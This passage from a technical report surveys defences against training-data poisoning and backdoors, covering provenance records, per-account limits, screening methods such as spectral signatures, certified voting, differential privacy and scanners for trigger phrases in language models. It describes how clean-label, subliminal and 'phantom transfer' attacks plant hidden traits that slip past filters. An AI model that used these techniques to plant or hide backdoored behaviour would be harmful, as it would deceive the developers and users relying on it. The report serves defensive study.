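The user messages in a conversation log are originals, so the developer has no earlier version to compare them with. The developer can still record which account each message came from and limit how much each account contributes. If an attack needs $m$ poisoned examples and the developer accepts at most $c$ from each account, the attacker needs at least $m/c$ accounts. With a limit of five ratings per account, the simulated voting attack that used 100 poisoned ratings would take 20 accounts instead of one.

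An attacker can easily open twenty accounts if they are free, so how well the limit works depends on how well the developer checks new accounts. The developer can train only on messages from accounts that are several months old, have a verified phone number or belong to paying customers. It can also look for groups of accounts that signed up together or send nearly identical messages. Each of these checks excludes some honest people. The arithmetic measures how much the attacker's work increases, but not how well the limits would work in practice.

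An overall limit can also miss the contributions that matter most. A user with 500 honest conversations about cooking does little harm, but another user's five conversations might be the only ones about a small company's product. It therefore makes sense to limit each account's share of the examples on any one subject. If the developer removes names before training, it can replace them with random codes and still count each account's contributions without knowing who made them.

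The same principle applies to paid contributors, although a low limit is impractical when a few contractors write the whole dataset. The company can instead assign the work so that no contractor writes all the examples of any one situation. A car company can similarly limit how many clips it accepts from one driver at one junction.

### Honest records of bad data

Provenance records show who supplied the data and whether it changed afterwards, but not whether the supplier was honest. If an annotator deliberately mislabels a stop sign, the false label still gets a valid signature, and later safeguards protect it from alteration. If somebody later suspects the annotator, the developer can use the records to pull out everything that person labelled.

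Signed data can also contain honest mistakes. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) lists Lyft Level 5, a public driving dataset, among those that specialised companies labelled to a high standard. But *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes searched. Many of the mistakes its software found involved clearly visible objects close to the recording car. In a separate internal dataset, the software found a motorcycle near the car that an earlier audit had missed. If Lyft had hashed and signed its labels on the day they arrived, the errors would have passed every later hash and signature check.

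A trusted source can also be compromised without knowing it. If an intruder alters a supplier's data before the supplier signs it, the signature will still be valid. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies assume honest maintainers and honest downloading programs. A dishonest or hacked maintainer could send one customer a different list. The researchers suggest publishing each version in a public log, as is already done with the certificates that identify websites, so that customers can confirm they all received the same list. This would expose a list altered for one customer, but not a false entry sent to everyone.

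The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from "known compromised data". Because of the word "known", a supplier who never looked for poisoning could sign truthfully. A certificate is more useful if it also describes the supplier's checks and their results, as the guidance recommends where possible.

### Missing records in public datasets

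Many public datasets have little provenance to check. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning. On the hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face, more than 70% of the licences were unspecified. Where Hugging Face did give a licence, 66% of those examined fell into a different category of permitted use from the one the researchers found, and the label was often more permissive than the dataset's author intended.

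They reduced the unspecified share from 72% to 30% by going back to the original papers and project pages. Much of the missing information therefore existed but had not been passed on with the data. They blame repeated repackaging, in which one person combines several datasets, another adds to the result, and users come to treat the collection as a single source.

In a later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tried to trace about 152,000 Hugging Face models, most of which had at least one "like" from a user, back to their training data. They could link only 39,942 (26%) to an identifiable training dataset, even when they counted datasets named by the earlier models these were built on. They could not match 19% of the dataset names they collected to an actual dataset. Developers may have kept better records privately, but someone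 who downloads one of the remaining models cannot tell from its page what data it was trained on.

Jewitt and colleagues also checked 1,015 datasets with permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay with the data. Of these datasets, 96.5% lacked the full licence text. Of the models trained on datasets with complete notices, only 27.59% kept those notices.

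Both audits were about legal compliance, and a missing licence is not a sign of tampering. But a licence is one short text file that people have a legal reason to keep. If even that is missing from most models, a record of who labelled each example is unlikely to survive. A developer who wants to use a dataset without such records can hash and sign it on the day it arrives, and note that its earlier history is unknown. The developer can then detect later changes, but has to examine the data itself for signs of earlier tampering.

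### Advice and legal duties

Most official texts on poisoned training data are advice. CISA's 2025 alert *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, which announced the joint guidance on 22 May, says defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review the guidance. Vassilev and colleagues state that NIST's guidance is voluntary. A company can still make such advice binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts.

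The NSA guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. Given the 250-document study and the German-language experiment, this seems a better remedy for scattered false labels than for a rare trigger.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning where appropriate. Article 10 requires their developers to consider how they collected their data and where it came from. Neither article specifically requires hashes or signatures.

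These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A chatbot that answers questions about late parcels would not normally count as high-risk. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity, but that provision does not mention training data.

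Article 15 does not apply directly to cars either. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle approval laws and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules under those laws. Until it does, a carmaker has no duty under Article 15 to protect its training data.

The main cybersecurity rules for vehicles are in UN Regulation No. 155, which applies in the EU and many other countries but not in the United States. To get a new type of vehicle approved, a manufacturer must show that it manages cybersecurity risks throughout the vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks on the manufacturer's servers but does not name data poisoning. A manufacturer could reasonably include its training data in the risk assessment, but approval is not evidence that it did. Many manufacturers organise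 this work using ISO/SAE 21434, a standard that is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, deals with AI more directly. It covers safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and it too is voluntary in itself. According to Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, it recommends that engineers analyse what could go wrong when they specify, design and build a dataset, then verify that the dataset meets its requirements.

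One example requires at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated fails. A fully annotated set of 11,000 would pass even if somebody had relabelled 200 stop signs as speed limit signs, because every image would still have a label. To catch that change, the engineers would have to add their own requirement, for instance that every label file must match its signed hash and that two people must have approved any change.

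## Screening the data and limiting the effect of any one example

If a dataset comes without a record of its history, the developer can look for tampering only in the examples themselves. Most screening methods search for examples that have an unusual effect on a model's accuracy or internal calculations, so they miss poison that has no such effect. Other methods leave the poison in the data and train the model to limit how much a few examples can change its answers.

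### Removing examples that lower accuracy

Developers can screen a training example by measuring how it changes a model's performance. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues describes one such defence, RONI, which was introduced by Nelson and colleagues, whose 2008 attack ruined a spam filter. The developer trains one model on trusted messages and a second on the same messages plus the suspect one, then tests both on other trusted messages. If the second model does worse, the developer discards the suspect message.

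RONI works best against attacks like the one on the spam filter, in which each message does a lot of damage by itself. One mislabelled stop sign among 40,000 would barely change a model's accuracy, so an attacker can get past RONI by spreading the damage over many examples. A backdoor can get past it too, because a backdoor doesn't have to lower accuracy on the trusted examples. RONI also takes a lot of computing, since screening a million examples would mean training about a million extra models, although later versions need less.

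Judging whole groups of examples makes small effects easier to measure. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested one such method, inverse self-paced learning. It works only if training on the poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones, and a clean-label attack can break that condition. For example, a picture of a stickered stop sign labelled "stop sign" may carry a trigger, but training on it still helps the model recognise stop signs.

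### Outliers and activation clustering

Outlier detection compares each example with others with the same label. In a simple version, the developer averages all the pictures labelled "speed limit", measures how far each one is from the average and removes the farthest. This works if the poisoned pictures are less typical than the clean ones. An attacker can defeat it by using typical-looking pictures, and it tends to remove clean pictures of rare situations, such as a sign half covered in snow.

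Pictures of the same thing also vary a great deal in colour, position and background, which can hide a small trigger. Developers therefore usually compare the pictures' representations in a trained network. A network processes a picture in stages, each producing a list of numbers, and the representation is the list from a late stage. It mostly reflects features the network uses to label the picture. If the network has learned the backdoor, the trigger is one of these features, so it should stand out more in the representation than in the pixels. To get these representations, the developer first has to train a model on the suspect data.

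In activation clustering, the developer sorts the representations of all the pictures with one label into groups and inspects any small, separate group. In the running example, the 200 stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" might form one group and the real speed limit signs another. The method relies on poisoned and clean examples forming separate groups, but an attacker who knows this can design poisoned examples whose representations mix with the clean ones. A separate group may also contain only clean examples, such as photographs taken at night.

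### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) look for the poisoned examples along a single direction, using the following steps.

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For every example $x_i$ with a given label, compute the representation $R(x_i)$. Average these to get $\bar{R}$, and subtract the average from each one.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred representations vary most.
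4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$, which is large if the example lies far from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the developer thinks the label could contain.
6. Repeat this for every label, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

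The direction of greatest variation is useful because two well-separated groups create a lot of variation along the line between them. If one group is much smaller, the average lies close to the larger group, and the smaller group gets the high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the squared distance between the average clean and the average poisoned representation is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of examples with that label that are poisoned and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on how much each group varies in any direction. If an attacker poisons a hundredth as large a share, the groups must therefore be ten times as far apart to meet this condition, although the method may still work when they are closer.

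Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures, each with a small mark, to one class of 5,000. In their main tests, the backdoor worked on 74% to nearly 100% of marked pictures before screening. Screening usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned pictures, and retraining brought the error rate on marked pictures to within about one percentage point of a clean network's. The method failed when they applied it directly to the pixels.

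The least successful backdoor, which worked on 74% of marked pictures, was also the hardest to remove. Screening missed 57 of its 250 poisoned pictures, but retraining with those 57 still in the data gave an error rate of only 2%. This fits the NIST report's observation that attackers face a trade-off between success and detectability. The method still found almost all the poisoned pictures when Tran and colleagues made the clean data more varied by merging cats and dogs into one class of "pets".

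The developer's main practical difficulty is guessing how much poison there is. If the guess is too low, some of the poison stays in. If the developer correctly guesses that 250 pictures are poisoned but does not know which class is affected, the procedure removes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 pictures removed are clean, and they probably include some of the unusual examples that make a backdoor harder to plant.

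Spectral signatures also fail if the attacker keeps the representations of poisoned and clean examples close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned pictures that did not show the trigger and whose representations lay close to those of clean pictures. In its tests, the spectral method could flag 135 pictures in each set of 800, 100 of which were poisoned. For most of the class pairs tested, the method flagged none of the poisoned pictures, even though it was told which class to search. According to the NIST report, neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering worked against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors.

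### Backdoors that look like natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no detector can work in general, because a trigger is a feature of the data like any other. Without some assumption about the clean data or the attack, a detector cannot distinguish a planted link between a feature and a label from a genuine one.

They support this with examples from image classifiers. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. An honest dataset could plausibly include cats in hats. In another example, the training data was unaltered, yet adding a small tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet model classify the picture as a tennis ball, whatever else it showed. Other researchers had found that deer antlers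 had much the same effect in CIFAR-10.

Driving data contain many rare cues that a developer wants the model to learn. A ball rolling into the road may appear in only a few clips, always followed by braking, and a filter that removes every small group of clips with a strong cue could remove these too. Information from outside the examples, such as their provenance, can still help. If the stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" all come from one supplier, while other suppliers label theirs correctly, the developer has a good reason to suspect them, which the pictures alone could not provide.

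Khaddaj and colleagues then propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To measure a feature's strength, let $g(k)$ be how well models do on examples with the feature when exactly $k$ other such examples were in their training data. The strength is the gain from one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A successful backdoor trigger has no effect on a model trained without the poisoned examples but controls the output of a model trained on all of them, so its effect must increase by a large amount at some point as those examples are added. If a natural feature had an even stronger effect, it would make a better backdoor than the trigger.

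To estimate these gains, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then removed the 10% of examples that seemed to contribute most to the strongest feature, or 20% in one test with more poison. The table covers four of their eight experiments and shows the models' accuracy on pictures containing the trigger, where higher accuracy means a better defence. Without screening, the models were about 87% accurate on ordinary pictures.

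| Poisoned share and type | No screening | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, wrong labels | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 5%, wrong labels | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 5%, clean labels | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 10%, simpler clean-label attack | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

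Spectral signatures did much worse here against wrong labels than in the original tests. This may be partly because Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and used a different network. They also used more poison. If all the poisoned pictures in the second row got the same label, they would make up about a third of that class and pull its average towards them.

The strongest-feature method was the most consistent, but it was clearly better than inverse self-paced learning only in the last row. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Developers are unlikely to train 100,000 copies of a car's perception system to gain that consistency. The assumption can also fail. In the second experiment, random halves of the data still contained so much poison that one more poisoned example made no difference, so the trigger looked weak until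 the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead.

### Filters for language-model data

Text filters can catch crude poisoning. A word-frequency filter removes examples with words that are much more common in the suspect data than in a reference collection, so it should flag 250 documents that share a rare trigger. A developer can also ask another language model to read each example and reject anything suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues confirmed that both kinds of filter stop standard poisoning attacks. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes how researchers have adapted spectral signatures to models of program code.

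Draganov and colleagues then tested filters against an attack with no suspicious content. They told a language model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to ordinary requests. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. The remaining answers were unremarkable, for example that 15 degrees Celsius is 59 degrees Fahrenheit. Models fine-tuned on them still became much more likely to name the subject when asked for a favourite of that kind. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named Reagan in 74% of its answers and Qwen3-14B in 96%, while the same models trained on clean answers never did. The effect was weaker in other combinations of model and subject, and Gemma-4-12B named Reagan in only 6% of its answers.

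None of the 11 data filters tested reliably prevented the attack. One filter was a language model that knew the attacker's target and method. In another defence, a different model paraphrased every answer. A classifier trained on examples of the poison sorted new examples into five groups, four poisoned and one clean. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, applied to a general-purpose language model's representations of the text, did not solve the problem either.

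These conditions were severe because the datasets were entirely poisoned unless the researchers chose otherwise. When they mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the poisoned share. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Clean data therefore dilutes this attack, unlike the gibberish backdoor that needed about 250 documents. A company that draws its fine-tuning data from several independent sources is much less exposed than one that has a single outside model write all of it. A preference for a politician is a milder fault than a dangerous instruction, although the researchers also made the preference depend on a password.

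### Subliminal learning

The attack builds on subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported and named in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. According to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), the student named the owl its favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Clarke and colleagues' experiment with German and lists of numbers relied on the same effect.

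A filter that looks for meaning cannot detect the trait in such data, because the numbers mean nothing. The trait seems to lie in small differences between the numbers this teacher generated and those an unbiased copy would have generated. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the effect disappeared when the student's training ignored the digits where the teacher's predictions differed from the unbiased copy's. A developer could use this method as a defence only with access to the teacher or something close to it.

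The original effect largely depends on the teacher and student models being closely related. Draganov and colleagues note that it almost vanished when a Qwen model was trained on numbers generated by GPT-4o. Nief and colleagues found that it also depends on the training method. LoRA, a common method that reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called its rank. In their tests, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, traits passed on best at an intermediate rank, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

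The system prompt mattered just as much. In one test, a student model was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in 98% of answers under that prompt but in only 1% under Qwen's usual prompt, compared with a normal rate of 9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to transmit behaviour. But a developer who screens a trained model without the system prompt its customers use might miss a trait that appears only under that prompt. Nief and colleagues could not examine the training method behind Cloud and colleagues' results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish it.

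*Subliminal Steering* (2026) passed on traits far more reliably by altering the teacher's internal activity instead of just instructing it, and could even transmit particular phrases. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that handle both images and text, and it grew with the amount of data the teacher had written. This may matter to companies such as Waymo, which train small models on the output of large ones. However, a large teacher and a small student usually do not start from the same parameters, which should make the original effect less likely, and the traits tested were preferences, not driving errors. It is still worth recording which model produced any generated text or labels, since the content may give no clue.

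### Voting among separately trained models

A developer who can't be sure of finding every poisoned example can try to limit their effect. One approach, robust training, changes the training procedure. For example, the program can ignore the examples with the highest loss in each round, on the assumption that false labels are hard to fit. This should help against scattered errors, but it does little against a backdoor that the model learns easily, because the backdoor examples soon have a low loss.

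Partition voting gives a firmer guarantee. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi divide the training data into parts, train one model on each, and take the answer with the most votes. A hash of each example's content determines its part, so adding or removing an example changes only one part and at most one model's vote.

Suppose 100 models look at a sign, and 70 vote for "stop" while 30 vote for "speed limit". An attacker who inserts one example can at best turn one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two. After 20 such changes the vote is 50 to 50. If ties go to the original winner, the answer is still "stop". In general, with $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the answer survives any

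$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or removals, where $t$ is 0 if a tie goes to the winner and 1 if it goes to the runner-up. In this example the number is 20 or 19. Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part. The 70 to 30 vote therefore withstands only 10 altered pictures or labels.

The developer can use this result without having a clean dataset. If models trained on suspect data vote 70 to 30, and the attacker inserted at most 20 examples, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, since the guarantee covers only the effect of the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also holds for inputs with a trigger, provided the trigger would not fool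 models trained on the clean data.

The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 39,209 pictures of 43 kinds of German traffic signs. With 50 models, the vote was right for 89.2% of test pictures, and for at least half of the test pictures it was guaranteed to stay right after 20 insertions or removals in the training data. With 100 models, accuracy fell to 55.9% and the guarantee for half of the pictures fell to 4 insertions or removals, because the individual models were so poor that they often disagreed. On CIFAR-10, 50 models reached 70.2% accuracy, while a single network in the tests of spectral signatures reached about 92%.

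The results are much better if the developer can trust the pictures and only the labels are in doubt. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the pictures, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With 400 models, the accuracy on traffic signs was 95.8%, and at least half of the test pictures would still be classified correctly if 176 labels were changed. This could suit a car company that records its own street images but has an outside contractor label them.

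Training the 50 traffic-sign models took about 2.6 minutes each on one graphics processor, a little over two hours in total. Using them is a bigger problem, because a car would have to run all 50 on every picture. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) varies the design by using each example in several models to get stronger guarantees from the same data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both designs are close to the best possible if an unproven conjecture is true and the individual models need as few examples as possible to learn.

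Even when all the models agree, their vote can withstand changes to at most half as many examples as there are models. To be safe from the supplier in the running example, who could insert 200 pictures, the developer would need at least 400 models. Each would train on about 5,000 of the two million street images, and at most 12 of them would have a clean picture of a stickered stop sign in their training data. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly object that a model often needs features that appear in only a few examples.

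Voting suits a chatbot even less. A developer would need at least 500 language models, each pre-trained on a small fraction of the text, to withstand 250 inserted documents. The models would also rarely write the same sentence, so the developer would have to decide which responses count as the same answer. Voting is more practical for the small classifiers used alongside a chatbot, such as one that decides whether a conversation is too abusive to use in training.

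### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one example can affect the result of training. Researchers developed it to stop a model from revealing personal data. Training has to be partly random, and adding or removing one example may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a number the developer chooses. If an attacker changes $k$ examples one after another, the factors multiply:

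$$P(\text{outcome with poison}) \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, P(\text{outcome without poison})$$

An outcome can be any behaviour of the finished model, such as reading a stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign. Suppose this would happen in 1% of training runs on clean data. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, the factor is $e^1$, or about 2.7, so the attacker can raise the probability to at most 2.7%. With $k = 250$, the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, which puts the bound far above 100%. The attack might still fail, but differential privacy no longer limits its probability of success. To keep the factor at 2.7 against 250 examples, the developer would have to set $\varepsilon$ to 0.004.

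A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces accuracy. The usual training method caps how far each example can move the parameters, then adds random noise to every update, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise. The noise masks the effect of an attacker's few examples, but also that of the few legitimate examples that show a rare situation. The method's guarantee is normally slightly weaker than the formula because it includes a small additional probability, which also grows with $k$. The NIST report recommends weighing the loss of accuracy separately for each application. It suggests differential privacy against targeted poisoning without citing a test on driving data or large language models.

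The developer can also apply the limit to contributors instead of single examples. All the pages from one website, or all the ratings from one account, then count as one change, and $k$ is the number of websites or accounts the attacker controls. An attacker who publishes 250 documents on a single site has $k = 1$. But hiding the combined effect of everything a contributor supplied takes more noise for the same $\varepsilon$, unless the developer also limits how much it accepts from each contributor.

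## Testing a trained model for planted behaviour

Screening can miss poisoned examples, and a company that buys a finished model may never see the training data, so testers need to look for planted behaviour in the model itself. This is difficult mainly because most tests reveal a backdoor only if they happen to include its trigger.

### What an accuracy test measures

An accuracy test runs the model on examples with known answers and counts the mistakes. Availability poisoning causes mistakes on nearly all kinds of input, so a random sample will contain plenty of them. If false labels have cut a sign classifier's accuracy from 95% to 88%, a test on 2,000 pictures will show about 240 mistakes instead of 100, far more than chance would explain. Smaller losses are harder to detect because, in a test this size, chance alone typically moves a 95% score by about half a percentage point, roughly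 what the random forests lost in Khan and Abusaqer's experiments.

The test examples should also come from a different source than the training data. Suppose the developer with two million street images sets aside a random tenth of them for testing. The test set will include about 20 of the supplier's 200 stickered stop signs, still labelled "speed limit". A model that has learned the backdoor will classify those signs as speed limit signs, and the test will count these errors as correct answers.

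A backdoor can escape even a large and honest test. If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the probability that it passes $n$ random tests without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model fails on 0.1% of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 random tests is about 5%. A tester who sees no failure in that many tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For $n$ random tests without a failure, this limit is about $3/n$.

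The result applies only to inputs like those in the test. If none of the 3,000 pictures showed a stop sign with a yellow sticker, the model could misread every such sign and still pass. If stickered signs made up one in 100,000 ordinary pictures, the test would have about a 3% chance of including one. If only the attacker ever uses the sticker, adding more ordinary pictures will not help. A much smaller test on stickered stop signs would expose the fault, but only a tester who had thought of stickers would run it.

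Even for ordinary inputs, a 0.1% failure rate may be too high. At that rate, a chatbot that has a million conversations a day would fail in 1,000 of them.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester who has the model's parameters can work backwards from its outputs to find a trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first method to do this was Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It relies on a backdoor letting a smaller change to the picture alter the model's output. A small yellow square is enough to make a model with the backdoor read any picture as a speed limit sign, while someone would have to paint over much of each picture to get the same result from a clean model.

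Neural Cleanse takes each output class $y$ in turn and searches for the smallest patch that sends a set of clean pictures to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $\Delta$ is a pattern, and the mask $m$ sets how much of the pattern replaces the picture at each pixel. The first term is small when the model gives the altered pictures the label $y$, and the second grows with the size of the patch. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The program adjusts the patch step by step, much as training adjusts parameters, but leaves the model unchanged.

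It then compares the patch sizes. If 42 of 43 sign classes need patches of 200 to 400 pixels and "speed limit" needs only 30, the "speed limit" class is suspect, and its patch roughly shows the trigger. Later versions are faster and can handle several triggers. A related method, Artificial Brain Stimulation, activates the network's internal units and measures the response to work out what the trigger looks like.

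The search assumes that one small pattern in a fixed place will send any picture to one class. Few of the driving triggers work this way. A traffic cone changes in size and shape as the car approaches, and Liao and colleagues fitted each trigger to its own scene, so the poisoned pictures need not share any patch of pixels. In the attack by Shuai and colleagues, the yellow rider moves and grows across four frames. When the trigger is two cars passing at once, each frame on its own may look ordinary. A backdoor that works only on red cars will fail on most clean pictures used in the search. Lane detectors have no list of classes to try, so the tester would have to guess which false output the attacker wanted.

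The method can also raise false alarms, because a clean model may have shortcuts of its own, such as the ImageNet model's response to a tennis ball.

Another approach is to train a second model to recognise backdoored models. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this requires first training thousands of example models, which would be very expensive for models the size of a modern chatbot.

### Scanning a chatbot for trigger phrases

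Image methods do not transfer easily to text. A program can make a pixel slightly yellower and see whether that helps, but it cannot change a word by a small amount. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are about $30{,}000^k$ possible triggers of $k$ tokens, or more than $10^{22}$ for five tokens. They add that some ordinary words are already strongly associated with the output under test and cause false alarms unless the tester excludes them. "Wonderful", for instance, would push most models towards calling a review positive.

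In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a way to narrow the search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses training data the poisoned model has memorised.

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. A poisoned model often writes out memorised training examples, including the trigger.
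2. Find strings that recur in these outputs and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and look for three signs. With a real trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, becomes unusually certain of its next words, and gives a different answer from its normal one.
4. Try the ten best candidates on more questions, and flag the model if one of them changes its behaviour sharply.

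The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed hateful sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It found 83% of the backdoors in 12 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two earlier scanners.

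These results are good but cover a narrow set of attacks. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and the same target sentence, and the researchers had poisoned 39 of them by fine-tuning. The method raised no false alarms in 13 models, but by the calculation used for the 3,000 tests, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but its last step used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a tester still has to decide which kinds of change to measure.

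Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner needs the model files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and has not been tried on models that combine text and images. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

### Looking inside the model

A trigger can also be a subject or attitude with no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for such triggers by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. They fine-tune the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models 518 groups of prompts on many subjects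 and rank the groups by how much the models' activity differs.

Researchers planted one backdoor that made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for all groups, and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7. Neither group contained the full trigger, but the two results together would have given a tester a good idea of it. The method is much less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary password, because there are no related subjects to test. The researchers also tried the memory-extraction step of Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

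Running a suspect model may be risky if the model can issue commands. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a program that avoids this risk by examining only the model's parameters. The program subtracts the original model's parameters from those of the fine-tuned version, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so the program compares each score with those from about five clean fine-tuned models. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the program ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

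A fourth scanner, Neural Sentinel, combines several of these approaches. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested it on 22 models, five of which had backdoors.

| Method | Models tested | Backdoors found | False alarms | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 47 backdoored and 13 clean, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with a fixed output, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 | Model files |
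| Haselhorst and colleagues | 8 backdoored, about 7 billion parameters | All 8 gave a signal | No rate, because the method gives a ranking | Parameters, a clean model and a fine-tuning run |
| Khilar | 14 backdoored and 6 clean, under 1 billion parameters | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | Parameters, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions |
| Tanveer | 5 backdoored and 17 clean | 4 of 5 labelled "backdoored" | 0 of 17 labelled "backdoored", but all 17 labelled "suspicious" | Model files |

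Neural Sentinel labelled every clean model "suspicious", as well as the one backdoored model it missed, so on this evidence the label does not help distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. The scanner was developed using these same models, so its results on unfamiliar models may be worse.

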